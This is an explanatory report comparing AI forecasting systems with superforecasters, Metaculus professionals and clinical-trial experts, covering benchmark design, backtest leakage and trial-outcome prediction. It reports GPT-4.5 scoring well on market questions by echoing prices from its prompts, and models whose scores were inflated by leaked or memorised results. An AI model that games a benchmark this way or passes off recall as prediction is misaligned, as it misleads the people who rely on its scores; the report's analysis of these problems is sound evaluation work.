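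One of those flaws, according to Good Judgment, is that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". This is only partly right, because they did discuss the questions during the second half of the exercise. Its objections about the number of forecasters and the lack of updating are stronger. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the ForecastBench average, and lets them revise their forecasts as news comes in. In the contest, neither side could revise a forecast after the deadline, which deprived the superforecasters of one of their usual strengths.

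Readers have also argued that the contest is biased against the models. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noted that the contest compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. That objection is weaker now because the leading entries also combine many forecasts.

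Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. Some "market" questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are about as data-driven as the dataset questions. The company's clients more often ask about unfamiliar political situations with little data. Developers also now know the templates for dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, while the superforecasters could not prepare this way in 2024.

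ForecastBench also has no questions with more than two answers and no conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a recession. After talking to researchers at the Institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top people on ordinary questions. Tests about a year earlier had found the models of the time much weaker on conditional questions, and the researchers thought AI systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

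Good Judgment said it had not seen language models match superforecasters in its client work, though it called the sample small. It also cited professional forecasters' large leads over models in Metaculus' live contests, where both answer the same questions. That lead has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.26 head-to-head points.

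### Copying the market

A forecaster can do well on market questions by repeating the market's price, and ForecastBench's prompts for the main leaderboard include each question's price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues became suspicious in October 2025 when GPT-4.5 scored best among the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the market price.

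This tactic earned GPT-4.5 a good score without showing that it could forecast. Its rank would not help someone who needs a forecast on a question no market covers. In July 2026 Good Judgment complained that the Institute had not mentioned the problem in its parity announcement, and that nobody had checked whether the new leaders were also relying on market prices.

Cassi's system did use market prices. It made its own forecast, compared it with the market price and, if the two were far apart, had a model review the difference. This step improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap between it and the superforecasters in January 2026. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

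Good forecasters should use market prices when they have them, so a harder test is whether they can improve on the price. Dominus tested this on the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, counting many versions of the same models. Submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 in August 2026, and about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. The Institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

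Dominus then compared each entry with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is slightly more accurate than the older price in the prompt. Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the due-date price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries will look better by luck. The two closest to significance were Cassi's system, 0.0220 better than the price (p = 0.004 before the correction), and the superforecasters, 0.0173 better (p = 0.017).

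Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. The argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the contest included from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because of its high score on largely the same questions. Still, copying the price exactly would give an adjusted score of zero, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's result.

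Murphy made a similar comparison with a baseline that used no language model. It gave the market price on market questions and the base rate for that kind of question on dataset questions. Across 400 questions from two rounds in October and November 2025, this baseline scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. An earlier version of Cassi's system scored 70.8, and Grok 4.20 beat the baseline by 1.4 points on the one round it entered. Neither difference was statistically significant. Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod Labs, did worse than the baseline. All three systems were near the top of the leaderboard in April 2026.

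### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecasting system against the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, which summarised the test in July 2026, the AI system did about as well as the market but no better. According to the system's own explanation, its forecast for the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market-based trackers.

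Good Judgment reported that superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90% before catching up. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' gain was small. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a correct forecast scores 0 at 100% and 0.0064 at 92%, while a wrong forecast of 100% scores 1. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole test covered little more than a dozen decisions. Both the summary and the claim of a consistent lead come from Good Judgment, whose forecasters won.

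### Why backtests flatter models

Developers cannot wait months for a live contest to test each change to a system, so they rely on backtests, where leakage is hard to prevent.

Search engines' date filters can let later information through, because web pages change after publication. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search service to use only information available on July 21, 2024, and give the share price of the fashion company Tapestry. The service returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an older page. When they asked about a chess player's rating as of the same date, it drew on the current Wikipedia article and revealed results from December 2024 and January 2025.

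A 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting shows how a backtest can go wrong. According to Metaculus, a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Before the researchers applied Platt scaling, a statistical correction that is a form of extremizing, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. They did not apply the correction to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi, one of the researchers behind ForecastBench, tested the system on other questions and could not reproduce its lead. Metaculus considers leakage a plausible cause, because there was confusion over the model's training cutoff and the articles its search found had unreliable dates.

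### How later systems measured leakage

Bridgewater, an investment firm, built AIA Forecaster with these problems in mind. Ten copies of a language model research each question separately. Another model then searches for facts that might settle their disagreements and, if confident, replaces the average forecast with its own. Finally, Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%, turning 80% into about 92%.

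Alur and colleagues ran AIA Forecaster on the questions the superforecasters had answered in July 2024, so their comparison needed no extrapolation. The system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The superforecasters' score is higher than the 0.096 in the original results mainly because Alur and colleagues counted every forecast equally, and most forecasts were on the harder dataset questions. AIA Forecaster still scored better after they applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts, a step the 2024 study had not taken for its crowd.

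They then had a language model flag search results that revealed later information, and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. Of the 81 results it had flagged, 16 were real leaks. The other 421 included nine leaks it had missed. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained a leak.

A rate that low can still affect many questions, because each forecast uses many results. If leaks were independent, forty results would include at least one leak about half the time. Alur and colleagues checked how much the leaks could matter. Before the system's final corrections, its score was 0.1159. It rose to 0.1161 when they removed everything the model had flagged, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags. Leakage that the flagging model could detect therefore explains very little of the system's score.

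The same audit found leaked information in 17% of the news searches run by OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a separate set of 1,610 questions. The leaks affected 57% of the questions. The model had scored 0.1076, apparently beating the prediction market's 0.1106, and without the audit it would have looked like the best forecaster in the study.

AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 on those questions, which came from heavily traded markets in politics, economics and AI. This was worse than the market's score, but the system's forecasts still added information. A weighted average of two-thirds market price and one-third system forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone. In a live test in August 2025, where leakage was impossible, the system scored 0.1002 on 64 questions and the market 0.1111, but the sample was too small to show which was better. When Alur and colleagues turned off the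 system's search tool, it scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time.

Murphy's system, which he calls the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. He used four defences against leakage:

- The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second language model removed results that seemed to reveal later events.
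- The data tools cut off every series at the forecast date.
- The software blocked the websites used to resolve the questions.

A further check by another model still found later information in about 1.5% of the remaining results.

On the 400 questions from late 2025, Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, significantly better than Cassi's 70.8 and the 69.9 of the rule with no language model. Nearly all of its statistically clear gain over the rule came from dataset questions. On market questions, its 2.3-point lead over the market price could have been luck. The comparison also favours Murphy's system in one respect, because its rivals made their forecasts live in 2025, when no leak was possible, while Murphy ran his system months later with a newer language model. Any leakage that got past his defences could therefore help only his system.

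## How do AI bots fare against professional forecasters in live tournaments?

ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Metaculus avoids that time gap by asking bots and professional forecasters the same questions in the same week. In its live tournaments, a team of ten professionals clearly beat a team of the ten best bots in three of the four contests held in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the two teams were nearly tied.

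### How the tournaments work

The contests are part of FutureEval, which offers developers $175,000 a year in prizes and also ranks the major language models on a fixed prompt (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January 7 to April 15. Metaculus opened 327 questions, one every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer each. The questions ranged from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to the price of gasoline in April. Metaculus also gave 100 of them, drawn at random from each week's batch, to ten professionals chosen for their record on the site and their clear explanations. It dropped one of these questions as ambiguous, leaving 99 for the comparison.

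The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots, so no bot could copy them the way some ForecastBench entries copied market prices. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, so they always had the latest news. A professional who answered on the first day had to return and update the forecast to use that news.

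To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranked every bot on the 227 questions that the professionals did not get and took the top ten.

### The results by season

Metaculus also enters its own "plain" bots, which run one news search, give a language model the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and combine the answers. The table shows the model and rank of the leading plain bot in each season. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

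| Season | Leading plain bot | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o, 4th of 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview, 6th of 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | o1, 1st of 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | o3, 2nd of 96 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1, 18th of 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% probability, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they typically gave it about 59%.

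The professionals' lead over the bots widened in early 2025. Metaculus suggested this was because it had just added multiple-choice and numeric questions, which the bots handled badly, and because the professionals had learned to work as a team. The bots still seem to have improved over the same period, since the plain GPT-4o bot fell from 4th place to 82nd in a year as newer entrants passed it.

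The drop in the gap from 20 points to about one is too large to be luck, since the intervals for the two seasons are far apart. The series has no score for fall 2025, so it is unclear whether the bots caught up suddenly or gradually.

In summer 2026 the bot team scored −0.26, and Wilson found no significant change from spring (p = 0.784). No results for fall 2026 had appeared by early December. The leading bot makers mostly used GPT-5.4 in the spring contest, and developers have released stronger models since then.

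### What an interval that includes zero means

The spring interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are compatible with no true gap, a four-point lead for the professionals, or a two-point lead for the bots. This rules out a deficit for the bots like that of 2025, at least on questions of this kind, but does not show that the teams are equally good.

An interval that includes zero does not establish a tie. The interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 also included zero, but the bots lost the next two contests by 17.7 and 20 points.

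Determining whether a gap this small is real would take many more questions. The width of the spring interval implies that the score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, the interval would typically exclude zero only after about 800 questions, or eight seasons like this one.

The p-values for the two 2026 seasons are not directly comparable because the spring value of 0.247 is one-sided, covering only leads for the professionals, while the summer value of 0.935 is two-sided, covering leads in either direction. The two-sided value for spring would be about 0.49.

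The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Its p-value implies an interval of roughly −6.5 to 6, wider than the spring interval. Anyone claiming parity should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would matter. With a limit of five points, only the spring result would pass, and narrowly.

### How the teams could tie while the professionals led individually

When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the 99 spring questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and the tenth finished behind two bots. This is consistent with a near-tie between the teams, because combining forecasts helped the bots more.

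Suppose three professionals give an event 68%, 70% and 72%, while three bots give it 45%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Each team's median is 70%, so the teams tie. Compared with a forecast of 70%, the bot at 45% loses 44 points and the bot at 90% gains 25, so the average bot does about six points worse than the average professional. If different bots stray from the median on different questions, every professional will outscore every bot over a season while the teams stay tied.

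In the spring data, the best bot scored −4.51 on its own against the professionals' team, while small teams of bots scored around −2. The professionals probably had less to gain from combining their forecasts, since they had read each other's forecasts and arguments before the deadline.

The individual ranking is also less decisive than it seems, because skipping questions lowers a forecaster's score, as it does in the Metaculus Cup. GreeneiBot2, the top bot, answered 94 of the 99 questions and averaged 20.5 points, almost the same as the ninth professional's 20.6. Preseen-Chestnut, from the forecasting company Preseen, averaged 23.2, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 questions and its average could be off by about 12 points either way. In the summer contest, four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

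### Why the professionals won more questions

The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but their average lead was tiny because many of the bots' wins were larger. Log scoring can easily produce this pattern. If the professionals give an unlikely event 2% and the bots give it 10%, the professionals gain 8.5 points on the bots when it doesn't happen and lose 161 when it does. A slightly overconfident forecaster can therefore outscore an opponent on most questions and still finish with a lower total.

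One question can change the average score substantially. In an earlier season, one question was about how well Metaculus' own bots would place in a contest against people. The professionals gave the outcome that occurred a 0.7% chance, because Metaculus' bots ranked 277th and 299th at the time. The forecasting bots gave it 81% and gained about 475 points. Over a hundred questions, that result moves the average by almost five points, more than the gap in spring 2026. According to Metaculus, the forecasting bots had not found the current rankings and were simply optimistic about AI progress.

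### Results by type of question

| Type of question | Q2 2025 score (questions) | Spring 2026 score (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | 3.47 (21) |

The bots improved on all three question types and outscored the professionals on numeric questions in spring 2026. Metaculus advises readers not to put much weight on these differences because the samples are small. With nine multiple-choice questions, one very inaccurate forecast could account for the entire deficit. The spring numeric figure also covers only 21 of the 27 numeric questions that the professionals answered.

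The format may also favour bots on numeric questions. A person draws a probability curve by clicking on a screen, while a bot submits its curve as data and can place spikes on the only possible values, such as whole numbers of aircraft. These spikes raise the bot's score without reflecting better knowledge of the future. Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it notices the problem. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, which would otherwise give bots their worst scores.

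### How many bots to combine

Adding bots to the team improved its score only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well. The team of four scored best, but its lead could easily be noise. Scores worsened beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around fifty bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while the top ten scored −0.26.

Metaculus adds bots to the team in order of skill, so each new member is weaker than the last. Taking the median limits the effect of a few stray forecasts, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most members share, and many bots use the same models and news services.

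Some developers look for models that make different mistakes. Mantic, a forecasting startup whose bot finished fourth among the bots in spring 2026, found in backtests that its best combination used four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained on forecasting questions. The trained model was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, and Mantic included it because its errors differed from the others'. Metaculus notes that Mantic had not used this combination in a live contest. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring, also added Grok because it made different mistakes.

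### What separated good bots from weak ones

Until mid-2025, the choice of language model mattered most, and a simple bot running a new model could finish near the top. By fall 2025, almost every developer was using a leading model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that differences in "scaffolding" had come to matter much more. Scaffolding is the software around the model that plans searches, requests several forecasts and combines them.

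Prize winners in that contest called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for other entrants. They also used more research sources, and a third of them looked up similar questions that had already resolved, which none of the others did. These comparisons are rough because only ten of the 39 developers who responded had not won a prize. Among the winners, those who capped their forecasts to avoid extreme probabilities tended to score higher. A cap limits how much a bot loses on the log score when it has misread the question.

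The spring 2026 survey was less conclusive. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers 48 bots and tests 33 features for a link with high scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. Four features had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Metaculus' experiments with its own bots are better evidence because they changed one thing at a time. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won every time. The chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 256 if the pairs were independent, but they all answered the same questions. Changing the search service made no clear difference across eleven bots that all ran DeepSeek-R1.

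Long development did not guarantee success. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, and in fall 2025 the hours developers reported had almost no correlation with their scores (0.08). Reliability mattered more than some developers expected. For example, nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

### Are purpose-built systems months ahead of plain models?

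In May 2026 Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding improved a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025 the five best purpose-built bots running on GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equaled about 5.5 to 12 months of progress.

That estimate is less reliable than it looks. Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the scores, so some of their lead was probably luck. Peer scores also depend on the opponents, so a point won against bots may not equal a point on the leaderboard where Metaculus tracks plain models.

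In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus' own bots reached the top ten. Some of the other developers' advantage came from newer models, so the result is weaker evidence for scaffolding than it seems. Developers could switch models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. The best plain bot ran on GPT-5.1 throughout, and nine of the ten highest-scoring developers who answered the survey had used GPT-5.4.

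Estimates differ on when a person with an ordinary chatbot will have forecasts as good as a professional's. Metaculus extrapolated its trend linearly and projected June 2027 for plain bots. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that plain models were only about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

Such predictions have already lagged behind results. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* applied the nine-month figure to Metaculus' trend and estimated that purpose-built systems would reach parity in about six months. The spring tournament, in which the bot team came within 1.25 points, had closed in April, but Metaculus did not publish its analysis until September.

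### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's main contest for people, but they cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). The Cup has about fifty questions a season. Metaculus' plain Gemini 2.5 Pro bot placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that fall. Purpose-built systems have since done much better, and in spring 2026 a Preseen bot came third, behind two people.

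In early July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On August 20, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the forecaster benshindel with 621. Cassi's bot was fourth and Mantic's fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, attributes this success mainly to the amount of research a bot can do. For a question on Ethiopia's election, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic PDFs, and for another question it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville works with Preseen but is cautious about the standings, calling them "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests.

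The Cup is a looser test than the contest with the professionals. Metaculus reveals the crowd's forecast on its ordinary questions after a time, and that forecast has ranked among the site's ten best over every two-year period since 2016, so an entrant can do well by staying close to it. Luck also plays a large part over fifty questions. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring top ten with the summer standings in early July, only two of the people and two of the bots were still in the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

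## Who predicts clinical trial results better?

Forecasters of clinical trials include specialists who have spent their careers on the subject, whereas the professionals in Metaculus' tournaments are mostly generalists who forecast whatever is in the news. Trials also suit machines better than wars do, because public registries hold records of thousands of past trials. Researchers have mostly tested the experts and the machines separately, on different trials, and neither has done especially well.

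In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. The trial is "positive" if the new treatment does significantly better on the primary outcome, the measure the researchers named in advance. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test the treatment on large groups.

### Experts on other people's trials

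In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021) asked 137 specialists in lung, colorectal and genitourinary cancer to estimate the probability that each of five ongoing trials in their own field would be positive. The average forecast was 34%, close to the 40% of trials that turned out positive, but the oncologists could not tell which trials those would be. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.29. Random guessing would have scored 0.33 and answering 50% every time 0.25, while an algorithm based on past success rates scored 0.19.

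Forecasting 40% for every trial would have scored 0.24, about 0.05 better than the oncologists' individual judgments. Their slight pessimism explains less than a tenth of that gap. The rest is roughly what forecasters would lose if their answers scattered by 21 points around the average in a way unrelated to the trials' outcomes.

The usual measure of discrimination in this field is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive trial than to a randomly chosen non-positive one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The oncologists' AUC was 0.52. Combining their forecasts removed much of the scatter and improved the Brier score to 0.25, but it could not add knowledge that none of them had, and the combined forecast's AUC was only 0.43.

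The sample was only 15 trials, five in each of three specialties, and about six were positive. With so few trials, a forecaster with no skill would typically score about 0.16 above or below 0.5. The result therefore does not show that the crowd was worse than chance, and a crowd with modest skill could easily have looked unskilled.

A second study was more favourable to the experts. In 2017, Doussau, Kane and colleagues tested 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma for *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (2023). They randomly assigned some to a short training module, in which the experts forecast five recently completed trials and then learned how accurate they had been. All the experts then forecast trials that were still running, making 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials.

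The training made no reliable difference. The AUC was 0.73 with training and 0.70 without it (p = 0.24), and the Brier scores were 0.21 and 0.22 (p = 0.51). Five results are little feedback. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives each of five trials a 70% chance will still see two or fewer succeed about one time in six, which looks like overconfidence. The experiment is good evidence that a quick lesson doesn't help much, but it did not test the effect of years of scored forecasts.

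Both groups in that experiment clearly beat a constant 50%, which Doussau and colleagues had not expected after the earlier results. With only 15 trials in one study and 25 in the other, luck alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between an AUC of 0.52 and one of about 0.70. The experts probably have some skill, but these samples are too small to show how much. Tra​ials are also hard to forecast because doctors are supposed to randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better, which keeps out most of the easy cases.

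### Investigators on their own trials

The people who run a trial know it best and have the most reason to believe in it. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials between 2013 and 2017, and 740 replied. Each estimated how likely their trial was to have a positive result, recruit all its planned patients and finish on time.

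| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators' worst forecasts were about whether their own trials would finish on time. A forecaster who gave every trial a 0% chance of doing so would have scored 0.134, about a quarter of the investigators' score (lower is better). On the primary outcome they did no better than a constant 50% forecast, but their AUC of 0.76 is the highest in any of these studies. The AUC may be high partly because their trials ranged from early drug trials to tests of supplements and behavioural programmes, and likely successes are easier to spot in such a varied group than among five similar cancer trials.

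The investigators' forecasts of the primary outcome were poor mainly because they were too optimistic. Subtracting 16 points from every forecast would have improved the Brier score to about 0.22, similar to that of the cancer experts. That figure was calculated in hindsight, and a funder would need a record of earlier forecasts to know how much to subtract. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only one investigator in six replied and only 104 trials had reported a primary outcome when Benjamin, Hey and colleagues stopped collecting data.

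### Human Forest against random forest

*Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct contest between people and a model. It compares a crowd method with a random forest, a machine learning model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past trials into ever smaller groups by features such as phase or type of drug, and uses the success rate of the final group as its prediction.

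A human forest makes the same calculation, but people choose the groups. Forecasters search a database of past trials, pick the group they think most resembles the trial in question, and see how often trials in that group advanced. Software then combines their answers. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the aim was to get people to take the "outside view" by starting from similar past cases instead of the details of the present one.

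Suppose a forecaster must predict whether an antiviral drug will advance from Phase 2 to Phase 3. In this invented example, a database lists 120 antivirals that reached Phase 2, of which 40% advanced. Large companies backed 30 of the 120, and 60% of those 30 advanced. The smaller class is more relevant, but its rate is less reliable, with a typical sampling error of 9 percentage points compared with 4.5 for the larger class. Statisticians call the choice between such classes the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. If many forecasters choose separately, at least they won't all choose the same class.

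The COVID-19 version also had to estimate timing, because the important question was whether a vaccine would arrive in 9, 12 or 18 months. Any trial database includes some trials that are still running, and leaving them out biases the historical rate. The method therefore used survival analysis, a technique from medical statistics that counts an unfinished trial for as long as researchers have observed it. For example, a trial that has run for four months without advancing counts toward the estimate for those four months but not for later ones.

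Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials*, an entry in a database of pandemic research, describes a tournament that was to run from 2020 into 2021 and was open to anyone, with or without medical training. Entrants would take forecasting lessons, make forecasts over several months and regularly learn how accurate they had been. The researchers also planned to test combining the crowd's forecasts with the model's. The two grant summaries contain no scores, so they don't show whether the people, the model or a combination was most accurate.

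The pandemic was hard for both methods to forecast because regulators and companies moved far faster than usual, which made rates from earlier years a poor guide to dates. A random forest cannot adjust for this unless its data include something similar. A person can look for an unusually fast class of past trials, or simply raise the estimate, but may just as easily overcorrect.

Companies that sell trial predictions have made a looser comparison. BioSpace's *Man vs. Machine*, an undated trade article, describes an event at which Diviner, which uses human forecasters, and Molecular Health, which uses software, discussed ten trials. The software was more pessimistic, partly because it gave lower odds to small companies with little Phase 3 experience. It gave the depression drug zuranolone a 39% chance of success, and the trial succeeded. The article has no overall accuracy figures, and ten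 trials would be too few to show which company predicts better.

### The statistical models

Drug companies have long made forecasts by starting from the historical approval rate for a type of drug at a given phase, then adjusting it after discussing the particular project. Andrew Lo and colleagues at MIT tried to replace more of this judgment with machine learning, using features of more than 6,000 drugs and nearly 20,000 trials to predict which drugs regulators would approve. MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019) announced the study and the team's plan to publish its software. In 2021 Siah and colleagues reported on a challenge at the drugmaker Novartis that set data scientists the same kind of task.

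Felipe Feijoo, who worked on the Human Forest paper, had also built a random forest to predict whether a drug would move to the next trial phase. *Key indicators of phase transition for clinical trials through machine learning* (2020) reports an average accuracy of 80% in its highlights. The model drew on Biomedtracker, a commercial database compiled from company reports, according to *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2024).

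An accuracy figure like that is hard to interpret without the base rate. According to BioSpace, fewer than 30% of drugs in Phase 2 advance to Phase 3, so a rule that predicted failure every time would be right about more than 70% of Phase 2 drugs without any skill. None of these studies of statistical models had doctors forecast the same cases, so they cannot show whether the models predict better than doctors.

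### CT Open

Leakage is again a problem with language models, because a model's training data may include a trial's results. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring contest designed to address this problem. Four times a year, the organisers publish questions about trials that are likely to report soon. Entrants submit their answers before a three-month window opens, and only trials whose first results appear during the window count. Entrants may use any method, including web searches.

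Checking that no result is already public takes more work than it might seem. Companies and researchers may mention an outcome in a press release, a conference talk or a financial filing years before it reaches the official registry. CT Open's software screens each trial in three steps:

- GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 search the web for any results dated before the cutoff. If either model finds some, the trial is out.
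- The same two models look for results after the cutoff. If there are none, nobody can score the question, and the trial is out.
- The software runs three reworded queries through another search engine and looks up the trial's registration number in medical databases such as PubMed. Any early result removes the trial.

A researcher then spent two to four hours on each of 50 trials that had passed the screening and confirmed that 49 had no earlier results. For the other, the lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of the screening at 98% or more, but with one doubtful trial in a sample of 50, the true share with earlier results could be about one in ten. Their search of Embase, a subscription database of medical literature, is better evidence because it covered every trial that passed and found no early results.

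The approach was tested on two sets of past trials. The Winter 2025 set has 605 questions on 314 trials whose results became public after January 31, 2025. The Summer 2025 set has 857 questions on 240 trials, with a cutoff of August 31. About three-quarters of the questions ask whether the new treatment beat the comparison ("superiority"). Others ask whether the trial met an endpoint, or whether the treatment did better than, worse than or the same as the comparison ("comparative effect").

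The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each possible answer. Guessing scores 50% on the first two kinds of question and 33% on the third. The random forest and the neural network learned from 7,292 older trials, while the language models received a description of each trial and no special training.

| Forecaster | Superiority, winter / summer | Endpoint, winter / summer | Comparative effect, winter / summer |
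|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64% / 62% | 72% / 66% | 79% / 46% |
| Neural network | 58% / 68% | 72% / 68% | 75% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 68% / 72% | 70% / 59% | 52% / 60% |
| GPT-5 | 71% / 74% | 78% / 58% | 55% / 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% / 74% | 80% / 58% | 55% / 50% |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that simple methods remain competitive with language models and sometimes beat them, but the simple methods did best on the smaller groups of questions. On superiority questions, GPT-5 led the better of the two simple methods by about 7 points in winter and 6 in summer. Each set has only about 50 comparative-effect questions, and the random forest's score on them fell from 79% to 46% between sets, which suggests that these scores are unstable.

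Giving the language models about 15 similar completed trials, with their results, usually helped a little. This method resembles the human forest, except that software chose the comparison cases. When it didn't help, the model had usually missed an important difference between the old trials and the new one. For example, the open model Qwen2.5-14B found a closely related trial called MARVEL but did not account for the new trial enrolling the kind of patients MARVEL had excluded.

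Claude Opus 4.5 had a training cutoff of August 2025, so its training data could have included the winter results. Wang and colleagues note that it often beat the other two models on the winter questions and often trailed them on the summer ones, as would be expected if it had memorized some answers. But the endpoint scores are weak evidence of memorization. Opus fell 22 points between the two sets, and GPT-5, which Wang and colleagues did not flag as contaminated, fell 19, so the summer questions were probably harder.

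The published comparison includes only machines, though CT Open's rules would let a panel of oncologists enter. The first live round accepted submissions until May 31, 2026, and its leaderboard is due in September. The three leading models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with stronger ones.

### When recall passes for prediction

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how far memory can inflate a model's record. In October 2026, Fezzi gave the details of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked for the probability that each trial had run to completion. Claude's AUC was 0.923 and GPT-5.5's was 0.874, both far higher than any figure for human experts.

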